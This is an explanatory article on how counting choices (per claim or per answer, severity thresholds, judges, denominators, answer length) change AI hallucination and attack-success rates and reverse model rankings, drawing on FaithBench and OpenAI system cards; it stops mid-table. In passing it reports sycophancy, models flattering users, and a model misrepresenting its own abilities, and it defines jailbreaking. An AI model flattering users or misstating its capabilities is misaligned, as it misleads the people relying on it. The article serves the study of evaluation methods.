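# How counting rules and rare failures change which AI model looks safest

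## What does a safety percentage count?

Developers and outside researchers test AI language models, the programs behind chatbots, to measure how often they fail. They usually report the result as a percentage, such as the share of a model's statements that are false or the share of harmful requests it complies with. Buyers, regulators and journalists use these percentages to say which of two models is safer. Every such percentage depends on several decisions about how to count, and changing one of them can reverse the two models' ranking even though their outputs stay the same.

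Suppose models A and B each answer the same ten questions, and every answer contains ten factual claims. A makes ten false claims, all in one answer. B makes five, each in a different answer. A smaller share of B's claims are false (5% against A's 10%), but a larger share of its answers contain an error (50% against 10%).

Which model is safer depends on how people use the answers and whether they check them. An editor who must correct every false claim before publication has half as much work with B. A technician who follows each answer as a set of instructions, where one wrong step spoils the job, gets a usable answer from A nine times in ten and from B five times in ten. A reader who checks one randomly chosen claim per answer will always catch A's bad answer, because every claim in it is false. The same reader has a one in ten chance of catching each of B's five faulty answers, and so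 misses 4.5 of them on average. But someone who receives A's bad answer and checks nothing is worse off than any of B's readers.

Two further ways of counting the same twenty answers give a different order again, and a tie.

| What counts as a failure | A | B | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false claim | 10% | 5% | B |
| An answer with at least one false claim | 10% | 50% | A |
| An answer with at least two false claims | 10% | 0% | B |
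| A ten-answer conversation with at least one false claim | 100% | 100% | neither |

### Hallucination and red-teaming

The example assumed that everyone agrees on what a false claim is. Researchers call such errors hallucinations, but they use the word in two senses. In the first, a model writes something that its source text does not support, such as a detail in a summary that is missing from the article. In the second, it writes something false about the world. In *FaithBench*, a test of how faithfully models summarize, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) give the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. They count a summary stating that water is odorless as a hallucination because the passage does not support it, even though it is true. The definition in the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is closer to the second sense: inaccurate or misleading information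 that a model presents as factual.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proposes using "hallucination" only for text that is inconsistent with the model's input or its training data, and "factuality" for correctness about the world. In one example, a user asks a model about the latest Summer Olympics after the 2024 Paris games, but the model's training data end in September 2023. It names Tokyo, which is false but consistent with its training data, so it is not a hallucination. Another model reads a document that places the 2024 games on Mars, and a user asks where the document places them. The model replies "Paris", which is true but counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the document. Bang and colleagues separate the two terms for a practical reason: a model that abstains when unsure will hallucinate less without knowing anything more. But outsiders can seldom inspect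 training data, so they build questions from Wikipedia and assume that most advanced models trained on it.

For a tool that summarizes contracts, the natural standard is whether the contract supports the summary. For a chatbot that answers from memory, users mostly care whether the answers are true. A model can do well on one standard and badly on the other, so a hallucination rate is hard to use without its definition.

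Red-teamers search for inputs that make a model misbehave, often by jailbreaking, which means writing prompts that get around its safeguards. They usually summarise their results as an attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) points out that this name is misleading, because the figure tends to be the share of attack *goals* that testers achieve, such as getting instructions for a phishing website. If testers try each of 100 harmful requests 50 times and count a request as successful when at least one try works, they divide by 100, not 5,000. Many teams want only to prove that a failure is possible, which takes a single reproducible jailbreak and no denominator. Problems arise when they turn their findings into a rate and compare it with someone else's.

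### The choices behind a figure

The first choice is which unit to count as passing or failing. It can be as small as a token (a word or part of one) or a span of a few words, or as large as a conversation or a user. Evaluators often inspect small units but report on large ones, so they need a pooling rule to combine the small verdicts into one. The second row of the table above uses an any-error rule, under which one false claim fails the whole answer. Bao and colleagues had annotators mark spans of a summary and grade the severity of each problem, then gave the whole summary its most severe span label, a rule they call worst pooling.

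When responses are graded on a scale, someone must also set a threshold. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, score 1,040 responses to harmful requests from 1 to 5. The attack success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted as successes, and 1.3% when only a 5 did, as in some published work. With a different scoring prompt and a scale from 0 to 10, changing the cutoff moved the rate only between 5.6% and 6.2%, because nearly all the scores were at the two ends of the scale. The threshold can therefore change the result a lot or very little depending on the scale, and readers can't tell which from the final percentage alone.

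A safety percentage depends on its denominator, which is easy to overlook. If B had declined three further questions, its five faulty answers would be 50% of its answers but 38% of the questions it received.

A safety percentage also depends on the prompts. Bao and colleagues chose passages for which existing hallucination detectors disagreed about most of the summaries, so that people would not spend effort on obvious cases. On these passages, 39% of the summaries by GPT-4o, the best model by that count, contained a clear and unwelcome hallucination. That rate should not be expected to hold for ordinary articles, and Bao and colleagues warn that even the ranking of the models may not.

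Finally, the percentage depends on the judge, the person or program that decides whether an output is a failure. Wan and colleagues describe a model that, when asked for fake news, produces a joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that it is untrue. A judge that searches for refusal phrases finds none and records a successful attack, but a human may well decide that the joke could not plausibly harm anyone. Wan and colleagues applied eight judges from the research literature to the same 520 responses from one model, Llama-3, and got attack success rates ranging from 1.9% to 7.7%. One of them also labeled the responses using a written guideline, which gave a rate of 5.0%. They also reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found five that develop their own definition of harm and 23 that give none. Most of the others take a definition from earlier work or leave it to the judge they use.

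A single document can mix many of these choices. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, gives the share of attacks that the model refuses, the share of its messages that comply with policy, the chance that at least one attack succeeds within 15 attempts, and the share of responses with any factual error. A reader cannot convert any of these figures into another without more data.

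Kaur (2026) concludes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate depends not only on the model but also on how testers provoke it, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling. Kaur works for the research arm of a security company, which has an interest in how others regard such tests, but the conclusion is nearly true by definition, and the figures from Wan and colleagues support it.

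### Ranking models and ranking judges

Some published tables rank models by how often they fail. Others rank detectors, which are systems that score outputs for likely failure, by how well they identify the failures. *FaithBench* uses the same summaries to rank ten models by their hallucinations and twelve detectors by their agreement with human annotators. The same program can also be both a judge whose verdicts produce the models' scores and a detector with a score of its own.

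The two rankings need different data. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) distinguish the benchmark from the golden set. The benchmark is a set of prompts that evaluators give the models, and the golden set is a collection of outputs with trusted labels that they use to test the judge. One of the paper's golden sets has 1,000 outputs, 83 of which are true safety violations. A judge's verdicts on these outputs fall into four groups.

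| | Truly a failure | Truly acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags it | 63 | 133 | 196 |
| Judge passes it | 20 | 784 | 804 |
| Total | 83 | 917 | 1,000 |

The basic rates all come from this table:

- **Prevalence** is the true share of failures: 83 of 1,000, or 8.3%.
- **Sensitivity** is the share of true failures that the judge flags: 63 of 83, or 76%.
- **False positive rate** is the share of acceptable outputs that it wrongly flags: 133 of 917, or 14.5%.
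- **Precision** is the share of flagged outputs that are true failures: 63 of 196, or 32%.

This judge catches most failures and wrongly flags only about one acceptable output in seven. But because acceptable outputs outnumber failures by eleven to one, two thirds of its flags are false alarms. An evaluator who saw only the judge's verdicts would report a failure rate of 19.6%, more than twice the true rate.

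Precision also depends on which class an analyst treats as positive. The figures above treat failures as positive. If acceptable outputs are positive instead, the same judge has a precision of 784 in 804, or 97.5%. Two vendors could therefore correctly report precisions of 97.5% and 32% for identical judges.

Rare failures affect rankings of models and rankings of detectors differently. When evaluators rank models, prevalence is what they want to measure, and a low value is a good result for the model. But when failures are rare, a small set of prompts may produce too few of them to distinguish one model from another. When evaluators rank detectors, prevalence is a property of the golden set, and changing it changes some scores even if the detector stays the same. If the judge above keeps its sensitivity and false positive rate but is given 1,000 outputs with only ten failures, it will catch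 about eight of them and wrongly flag about 144 other outputs, so its precision will drop from 32% to about 5%.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, has a different defect because a program can score well without catching any failures. The judge in the table is right on 847 of 1,000 outputs, while a program that never flags anything is right on 917. Collot and colleagues therefore recommend balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures and the share of acceptable outputs that a judge classifies correctly. The program that never flags anything then scores 50%, no better than random guessing.

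### The quantity and the estimate

Statisticians call the quantity someone wants to know the estimand, and the number calculated from the data the estimate. This distinction helps sort the ways a ranking of models can go wrong.

Chouldechova and colleagues use a medical trial to explain when two percentages can be compared. Suppose that 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the standard one. Doctors use these results to estimate survival among future patients. If the 65% instead referred to survival after two years, the comparison would be worthless, even with a million patients in the trial, because the two numbers would estimate different quantities. Few medical researchers would make this mistake, but Chouldechova and colleagues find it often in comparisons of attack success rates.

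They say such rates should be compared only if the quantities are comparable and the numbers are valid measurements of them. Defining a quantity precisely does not make it a valid measure of safety. One could define unsafe behaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus" and measure it without error, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

The ranking of A and B reverses only because the two rates measure different quantities. Every count in the example is exact, and each model's two rates are both correct. Real evaluations also have estimation error. A hospital might want to know how many of next year's answers to its staff will contain a dangerous error, when all it has is A's record of one faulty answer in ten. With so few answers, a standard calculation puts the long-run rate of faulty answers anywhere from about 2% to 40%. More answers to the same sort of question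 would narrow that range, but they would not help if the test questions differ from those staff ask, if the judge misses errors in drug names, or if most false claims are harmless.

Even when the grading is not in doubt, a score can estimate two different quantities. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement by the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second is more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are a sample of that population. One model can therefore clearly outscore another on the benchmark while it remains unclear which is better on similar questions in general.

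*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, a test in which AI systems solve real programming problems. Two of the top entries solved 396 and 394 of its 500 tasks, or 79.2% and 78.8%. This doesn't establish that the first entry would still lead if each software project in the test counted equally, instead of in proportion to its number of tasks, let alone that it is better at programming.

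## Can a model make fewer false claims yet give more faulty answers?

Models A and B in the opening example did this, but their errors fell in an unusually tidy way. In practice an evaluator may know only a model's rate of false claims and want to know how many answers will contain one. The simplest calculation treats every claim as a separate draw. If a claim has probability p of being false, it has probability 1 − p of being true. An answer with n claims is free of errors only if all n are true, and if the claims are independent this happens with probability (1 − p)^n. Under an any-error rule, the expected share of faulty answers is therefore

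1 − (1 − p)^n

The share of answers with an error grows quickly with length. If 1% of claims are false, about 10% of ten-claim answers and 63% of hundred-claim answers contain an error.

For A and B, which both make ten claims per answer, the formula gives 65% and 40% faulty answers, but the true figures were 10% and 50%. The formula fails because it assumes that errors fall at random, whereas A's were all in one answer and B's were each in a different answer. When all answers have the same length, the share of faulty answers lies between p, as with A, and n times p, as with B.

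Real errors probably follow A's pattern more closely than B's, because some questions are harder than others and one mistake often leads to the next. Suppose 80% of the questions a model answers are familiar and 20% are obscure, and that 2% of its claims are false on the familiar ones and 42% on the obscure ones. Overall, 10% of its claims are false, as with A. But only 35% of its ten-claim answers contain an error, about half of what the formula gives, because the false claims are concentrated in the answers to obscure questions. Nearly all of those answers are faulty, and further errors in them don't add to the number of faulty answers. When answers vary in length, using the average length in the formula also tends to overstate the share that are faulty.

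### When two models change places

One identity holds however the errors fall:

share of faulty answers = (share of false claims × claims per answer) ÷ false claims per faulty answer

For A this is 10% × 10 ÷ 10, or 10%. For B it is 5% × 10 ÷ 1, or 50%. A model with a smaller share of false claims can therefore have more faulty answers if its answers contain more claims or its errors are spread over more answers, and the difference is large enough to outweigh its lower rate of false claims.

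The second reason also applies when the pattern is less extreme than A's. The model asked both familiar and obscure questions gives faulty answers 35% of the time. A model with half its rate of false claims, scattered at random over answers of the same length, gives faulty answers 40% of the time.

Answer length alone can cause a model with a lower rate of false claims to give more faulty answers. Suppose two models make errors at random. Model C makes 25 claims per answer, of which 4% are false, and Model D makes eight, of which 8% are false. C's claims are false half as often, but 64% of its answers contain an error, against 49% of D's. If D's answers stay at eight claims, C gives more faulty answers than D once its own answers reach 17 claims.

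D's lower share of faulty answers does not show that D is safer. Someone who needs 24 facts can get them from one of C's answers, with about one false claim, but would need three answers from D, with about two false claims in total. The answer rate penalises C unfairly if its additional claims are useful, but fairly if they are padding, which exposes the reader to extra errors without any benefit. Neither rate can distinguish useful claims from padding.

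### OpenAI's figures for GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows a small reversal of this kind between two older models. OpenAI had four models with web browsing answer prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. Another model, also with web access, checked the answers for factual errors. For each of the four models, OpenAI published the share of claims that were false, the share of answers with at least one major false claim, and the average number of correct claims per answer.

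A slightly smaller share of claims were false for OpenAI's o3 than for GPT-4o (12.7% against 12.9%), but more of o3's answers contained a major error (22.0% against 20.6%). This may be because o3 made more claims per answer, about 8.8 against 7.8, and so had more chances to make a major error. These totals are estimates, found by dividing the number of correct claims per answer by the share of claims that were correct. For o3, that is 7.7 divided by 87.3%.

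| Model | Claims per answer | False claims | False claims per answer | Faulty answers if errors fell at random | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 7.5 | 4.5% | 0.34 | 29% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5-main | 6.5 | 9.6% | 0.63 | 48% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 7.8 | 12.9% | 1.01 | 66% | 20.6% |
| o3 | 8.8 | 12.7% | 1.12 | 70% | 22.0% |

The formula puts all four models in the right order, including the reversed pair, but its percentages are far too high. The published claim rate includes minor errors, while the published answer rate counts only major ones, so the overestimate doesn't necessarily mean that errors cluster heavily.

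This difference in severity could explain the whole gap. If major errors fell at random, 2.8% of o3's claims would have to contain one for 22.0% of its answers to be faulty, compared with 2.9% of GPT-4o's claims for 20.6% of its answers. Major errors would then make up between a fifth and a quarter of each model's false claims, which is plausible. The published numbers are therefore consistent with no clustering at all, but also with most errors being major and heavily clustered.

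The same ambiguity affects the reversal. If major errors fall at random, o3 has a lower rate of them per claim than GPT-4o but a higher rate per answer, because its answers are longer. But o3's errors might be more serious than GPT-4o's, in which case o3 could have more major errors both per claim and per answer, and the apparent reversal would come from comparing all errors with major ones. Distinguishing these explanations would require either the rate of major errors per claim or the share of answers with any error.

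The reversal is also small, at 0.2 percentage points in one direction and 1.4 in the other. OpenAI had people check claims extracted by the grading model, and they agreed with its verdicts 75% of the time. OpenAI found that, where they disagreed, the grader tended to identify errors better than the people did. Even so, a slightly different grader or set of prompts could rank o3 and GPT-4o the same way on both counts. The comparison illustrates well how a model can make fewer false claims yet give more faulty answers, but it is weak evidence about which model is more reliable.

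Both GPT-5 models did better than the models they replaced on both measures, but the size of the improvement depends on whether we count false claims or faulty answers. The share of claims that were false was 65% lower for GPT-5-thinking than for o3, and the share of answers with a major error was 78% lower. For GPT-5-main compared with GPT-4o, the reductions were 26% and 44%. Part of the difference arises because both new models made fewer claims per answer. GPT-5-main made 38% fewer false claims per answer than GPT-4o, so making fewer claims explains about two thirds of the gap between 26% and 44%. The rest must come from errors being less serious or concentrated in fewer answers.

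A claim rate also depends on how the grader divides a text into claims. The sentence "Marie Curie, born in Paris in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes" is wrong about her birthplace, which was Warsaw. If the grader treats the sentence as one claim, the claim rate is 100%. If the grader separates the birthplace, the year and the prizes, it is one in three. Finer splitting lowers the claim rate without changing the answer rate. The same card covers two other sets of prompts, LongFact, with prompts for detailed accounts of objects and concepts, and FActScore, with prompts for biographies. For both, OpenAI used o3 to list every relevant claim and then check the claims in batches of ten. OpenAI reported only claim rates for these sets, following the practice of the two benchmarks. Its summary that GPT-5-thinking makes over five times fewer factual errors than o3 is a comparison of rates, though it sounds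 like a count of errors.

### GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5

The answer rate improved more than the claim rate in the GPT-5 comparisons, but less in OpenAI's next widely quoted figures. The primary source for two of these figures is OpenAI's March 2026 announcement, *Introducing GPT-5.4*, which reports that the model's individual claims are 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's and its full answers are 18% less likely to contain any error. The safety evaluations in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) do not include these figures. Both rates here count errors of any severity, so a change in definition can't explain the gap between them.

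Longer answers would explain the gap if GPT-5.4 made about 22% more claims per answer, assuming that errors clustered in the same way in both models. But the gap can also arise with no change in length, because when most answers contain several errors, correcting one seldom makes the whole answer correct. OpenAI used prompts on which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models, so a large share of the answers may have been faulty to begin with. Suppose that 80% of GPT-5.2's answers contained an error. If errors were spread randomly across answers, the average answer would have about 1.6 false claims. Removing a third of those claims would leave about 1.1 per answer, and 66% of the answers would still be faulty. That is about 18% fewer faulty answers than before, which matches OpenAI's figure.

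OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports a wider gap. On prompts of the same kind, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its answers were only 3% less likely to contain an error. OpenAI says this is because GPT-5.5 tends to make more factual claims per answer.

By "23% more likely to be factually correct" in the first figure, OpenAI probably meant that claims were 23% less likely to be false, the kind of wording it used when it announced GPT-5.4. The literal reading is possible only if fewer than about 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, since no model can exceed 100%. If 80% were correct, GPT-5.5 would have reached 98%, reducing false claims by more than 90%.

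On that reading, its explanation holds up. With the same number of claims per answer, a 23% cut in false claims would reduce the share of faulty answers by as little as 3% only if about 98% of answers had been faulty before. If 80% had been faulty, the share would have fallen by 11%, and GPT-5.5 would need to make about a fifth more claims per answer to limit the fall to 3%. If few had been faulty, it would need to make about a quarter more.

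There is little independent evidence of such an increase. On OpenAI's health benchmark, GPT-5.5's answers were 2% longer than GPT-5.4's, and on the version for clinicians they were 15% longer. But length was measured in characters, which doesn't show how many claims the answers made, and neither test used the prompts that users flagged.

If the prompts for the two releases were comparable, the share of false claims fell by almost half from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, while the share of answers with an error fell by only a fifth. Someone who checks individual facts would have noticed a much larger improvement than someone who needs an answer with no errors.

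### Which rates the other cards report

In December 2025, between these releases, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave both rates for GPT-5.2, again counting an answer as faulty only if it had a major error. In July 2026, OpenAI dropped the claim rate from its card for GPT-5.6, which gave the share of answers with any error and the share that repeated the error a user had flagged. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) brought the claim rate back for three sets of prompts: conversations with many factual questions, cases that users had flagged, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. In the summary, OpenAI says that the updated GPT-5.6 Sol reduced "factual error rates" by roughly 60% on all three sets, but doesn't specify whether it means claims or answers.

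The system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, again has only the two answer-level measures. OpenAI writes that Astra makes "substantially fewer factual errors" than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it measured the share of answers with at least one error.

| Model, date | False claims | Faulty answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | minor and major errors | major errors only |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | any error | major errors only |
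| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | any error | any error |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | any error | any error |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | not reported | any error |
| GPT-5.6 update, August 2026 | any error | any error |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | not reported | any error |

The missing claim rate matters most for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models that OpenAI added to the Astra card later that month. OpenAI reports that both make substantially fewer factual errors than their GPT-5.6 counterparts on the same answer-level measures, and that their answers on the health benchmark are about 45% and 35% shorter, respectively. Suppose that half of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers contained an error, and that GPT-6 Sol made 45% fewer claims with the same share of them false. The share of faulty answers would then fall from 50% to about 32%. Some of the reported improvement may come from saying less, but we would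 need a claim rate to know how much. Astra is different because its answers to the health questions were about as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's.

The best-known hallucination figure for Astra comes from a different source, OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra*. On an "internal hallucination benchmark", Astra scored 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 12.2%. OpenAI does not state the unit. The benchmark appears in a table of alignment results, near a description of a "capability-hallucination evaluation" in which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent what it can do. This is probably the same test, since 12.2% is 2.9 times 4.2%. If so, the 4.2% concerns false statements by Astra about its own abilities. It shouldn't be read as a rate of false claims about the world or compared with the 4.5% for GPT-5-thinking.

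The number also changed after it was published. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post for Fortune. Astra's figure began at 4.2%, dropped to 2% within hours and was back at 4.2% the next day. Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. For a short time, Sol's figure was almost five times Astra's instead of about three times. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points and that it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained to her that the system card hardly describes the hallucination benchmark and doesn't even give the number of test items.

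### Correcting for length

Evaluators have several ways to stop the length of answers from deciding the order. Each of them introduces a choice of its own.

One option is to check the same number of claims in every answer. HalluHard, a benchmark for hallucinations in conversations with several turns, samples a fixed number of claims from each answer. If an evaluator checks five claims per answer for models C and D, about 18% of C's samples and 34% of D's will contain an error, so C looks safer, as it does when errors are counted per claim. Sampling also takes less work than checking every claim, and it gives short and long answers equal weight, whereas a pooled claim rate gives more weight to long ones.

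But a sample can miss the one error that matters. If an answer has a single false claim, a sample of five claims will include it 63% of the time when the answer has eight claims, but only 20% of the time when it has 25. Sampling a fixed number of claims suits a reader who looks up a few facts, but it hides the added risk of a longer answer from someone who will act on all of it. This is clearest in code, where one call to a nonexistent function may stop the whole program from running. For code, HalluHard judges whole answers.

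OpenAI's measure of repeated errors works in a similar way. Each prompt comes with one known error, so an answer has one chance to repeat that error, whether the answer makes five claims or fifty. But the measure can't detect new errors, and a short answer can pass by leaving out the subject that earlier models got wrong.

Another approach is to give credit for correct claims as well as penalising false ones. The creators of LongFact proposed a score called F1 at K for this purpose. K is the number of correct facts that a reader is assumed to want. Precision here is the share of an answer's claims that are correct. Recall is the number of correct claims divided by K, with a maximum of 1. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is high only if both are high. For an answer with S correct and N false claims, and S no greater than K, it simplifies to

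F1 at K = 2S ÷ (K + S + N)

A short answer makes five claims, all correct, and a long one makes 20 correct claims and five false ones. If K, the number of correct claims the reader wants, is 20, the short answer scores 0.40 and the long one 0.89. If K is 5, the short answer has everything the reader wants and scores 1, while the long one still scores 0.89. The long answer scores higher once K reaches 7, so the ranking depends on how much information someone decides a good answer should contain.

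The choice of K can outweigh even a large difference in reliability. As a rough check, the formula can be applied to the averages in OpenAI's GPT-5 card, as if every answer were average. GPT-5-thinking made 7.2 correct claims and 0.34 false ones per answer, and o3 made 7.7 and 1.12. With K at 10, GPT-5-thinking scores slightly higher. From K = 11 upwards, o3 scores higher, although a far larger share of its claims are false and more than four times as many of its answers contain a major error. When K is much larger than the number of claims models usually make, models raise their scores mostly by writing more.

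### Length adjustment on HealthBench

Length can also make a model look better than it is. In HealthBench, a test with 5,000 health conversations, graders check each answer against criteria written for that conversation. A longer answer has more chances to meet them. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI warned that developers could use long answers to raise their scores without making a model safer or more useful, and began to adjust scores for length.

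OpenAI set the size of the adjustment by running several of its models at different verbosity settings and estimating how much the score rises with length. The score of a 2,000-character answer doesn't change. On the main version of the test, answers lose 2.99 points for every 500 characters above that length and gain points at the same rate below it. GPT-5.1 averaged 4,222 characters, so it loses 13.3 points and falls from first place to last.

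| Model | Average length (characters) | Score before adjustment | Score after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 (2nd) | 57.7 (1st) |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 (1st) | 50.9 (5th) |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 (3rd) | 56.8 (2nd) |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 (5th) | 54.0 (4th) |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 (4th) | 56.5 (3rd) |

GPT-5.1 loses first place to GPT-5 at any penalty above about 0.4 points per 500 characters, so even a much milder adjustment would have removed it from the top. It falls to last place only above about 2.2 points, so that result is much less secure.

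The method assumes that extra text is worth the same in every model. If GPT-5.1's longer answers contained warnings that patients needed, the adjustment removes points those answers deserved. OpenAI also estimated the penalty from its own models, but in the launch post for Astra it applied the adjustment for the clinicians' version to Anthropic's Claude models, whose scores may rise with length at a different rate.

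The estimate is also less reliable for answers outside the range of lengths that OpenAI used to make it. GPT-6 Sol's answers on HealthBench averaged only 977 characters. The adjustment raised its score from 47.1 to 53.2, still below GPT-5.6 Sol's 57.0. OpenAI attributes the decline to answers shorter than the calibrated range, which covered fewer of the details that graders look for and did not receive enough credit for brevity. The adjustment raised Astra's score from 56.9 to 58.3, moving it from third to first among the seven models in OpenAI's comparison.

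OpenAI's measurements of length also changed between two cards published seven weeks apart. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4's HealthBench answers were 24% longer than GPT-5.2's (3,311 characters against 2,676). In April, after updating its implementation of the test, it reported that GPT-5.4's answers were 14% shorter (2,275 against 2,645). An adjustment for length is only as reliable as these measurements.

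### Turns, conversations and users

An answer is a collection of claims, and in the same way a conversation is a collection of answers and a user's history is a collection of conversations. The same formula applies at each level, as it does when testers repeat a request many times. (In tests with one short factual answer per question, such as SimpleQA, claims and answers coincide, and the main difficulty is how to count questions that a model declines.)

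For GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated that 0.056% of conversation turns, or about one in 1,800, would potentially violate its harassment policy if no other safeguards intervened. If every user had 500 turns in a month and the violations fell at random, 24% of users would receive at least one. If each violation went to a different user, 28% would. If the violations all went to users who received nothing else, 0.056% would. The turn rate is the same whether the problem affects a quarter of all users or very few of them very often. The second pattern seems more likely for harassment, since most people never ask for such material, but that is a guess about users that we can't check from the rate.

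This uncertainty is much greater than it was for claims and answers, because 500 turns leave far more room for clustering than eight claims do. Clustering also means that one model can do better than another per turn but worse per user. Suppose that every conversation has 20 replies, and that model E gives one unacceptable reply in each conversation, while model F gives 20 in one conversation out of ten and none in the others. Only 5% of E's replies are unacceptable, compared with 10% of F's, but all of E's conversations contain an unacceptable reply, compared with a tenth of F's.

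OpenAI's description of its own multi-turn tests mixes these units. Since March 2026 its cards have included simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. OpenAI says its standard tests judge only the last reply, while these check whether *any* reply violates policy, but it then defines the reported score as the share of replies that comply. If only the twelfth of 20 replies violates policy, the conversation passes a test of the last reply, fails a test of any reply and scores 95% on the share of replies. Under OpenAI's definition of the score, model E would beat model F.

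Percentage reductions have the same problem. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI reported that sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them too readily, had fallen by 69% for free users and 75% for paid users. It calculated these figures from a random sample of replies, so they measure the drop in how often replies were sycophantic in each group. The number of people who receive such replies may have changed by a different amount.

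OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) described an update to how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. OpenAI reported that the update reduced responses that fall short of its desired behaviour by 65–80%. Suppose 100 people had each received five such responses before the update. If each now receives one, the number of bad responses has fallen by 80%, but the number of people affected hasn't changed. If 80 of them now receive none and the other 20 still receive five each, the number of bad responses has again fallen by 80%, but so has the number of people affected.

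## How bad must an error be before an output fails?

For some published figures, OpenAI counted an answer as a failure if it had any error, while for others it set a higher severity threshold and counted only major errors. The failure rate at a given threshold is the share of outputs whose severity is at or above it. Each published rate is one point on a curve that plots this share against every possible threshold. The curve starts at the share of outputs with any error and falls as the threshold rises.

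One model looks safer at every threshold only if its curve lies entirely below the other's. If the curves cross, the choice of threshold determines which model looks safer. Suppose models G and H each give 100 answers, and each answer is rated by its worst error. G has 40 answers rated mild, four moderate and one severe. H errs less often but more seriously, with six answers rated mild, six moderate and eight severe.

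| What counts as a failure | G | H | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 45% | 20% | H |
| A moderate or severe error | 5% | 14% | G |
| A severe error | 1% | 8% | G |

An evaluator could avoid the threshold by weighting each error by its severity and averaging, but then someone has to choose the weights. If R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the three rates in a column of the table, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the harms of a mild, a moderate and a severe error, then

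average harm = w₁R₁ + (w₂ − w₁)R₂ + (w₃ − w₂)R₃

A model with the lower rate in every row would do less harm on average under any weights that rise with severity. Neither G nor H has the lower rate in every row, so the comparison depends on the weights. If a moderate error counts as two mild ones, G does less harm when a severe error counts as more than about 4.3 mild ones, and H does less harm otherwise.

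### Evidence that severity differs between models

In two 2026 projects, *HALAS* and *ERRORQUAKE*, researchers graded errors by severity instead of only counting them. For *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) had 21 models with downloadable weights answer 10,000 factual questions. Other models scored each answer in half-point steps from 0 (correct) to 4 (a confident invention). DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B had the same error rate, 58.6%, but their errors became rarer at different rates as severity increased. Wang measures this with a slope, b, that seismologists use to describe how much rarer earthquakes become as their magnitude rises. With each extra point of severity, the number of errors at least that bad falls by a factor of 10^b. The factor was about 4.5 for DeepSeek and 13 for Ministral, so a larger share of DeepSeek's errors were severe.

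Such differences seem plausible, but the ranking of models by slope is fragile. Based on the model judges' scores, 31 of 210 pairs of models had similar error rates but clearly different slopes. That number ranged from 7 to 58 depending on how Wang combined the two judges' scores. The headline figure of 85 pairs comes from human scores, which covered only 15 models (105 pairs) and about 35 answers from each. Merging the scale's nine levels into five also changed the ranking almost completely, with a rank correlation of 0.16 between the new and original orders (1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation).

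*HALAS* (2026), a collection of hallucinations by speech-recognition systems, used GPT-4o mini to classify them as minor, moderate or severe. Moderate hallucinations were the rarest for every system, so counting them as failures alongside severe ones would add relatively few. Counting minor ones too would add many, and more for some systems than for others. Three systems produced mainly minor hallucinations, while for three others more than 38% were severe.

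### FaithBench

The ranking of ten models in FaithBench shows what crossing curves do to a published table. Bao and colleagues had the models, all from 2024 or earlier, summarize the same 75 news and reference passages. Two or three annotators read each summary, marked every suspect span and gave it one of three labels:

- **Benign**: the passage does not support the span, but common sense or world knowledge does, so a reader would accept or even welcome it.
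- **Questionable**: people could reasonably disagree about whether the span is a hallucination.
- **Unwanted**: the span contradicts the passage, or adds something that is neither supported nor true.

For worst pooling, Bao and colleagues ranked "unwanted" as the most severe label and "benign" as the mildest. They also took the worst label across annotators, so one strict annotator could fail a summary. They published the failure rate at three thresholds.

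| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% (1st) | 53.3% (1st) | 66.7% (2nd) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.0% (2nd) | 53.3% (1st) | 61.3% (1st) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.0% (3rd) | 54.7% (3rd) | 68.0% (3rd) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.0% (3rd) | 61.3% (4th) | 82.7% (7th) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.3% (5th) | 66.7% (6th) | 77.3% (5th) |
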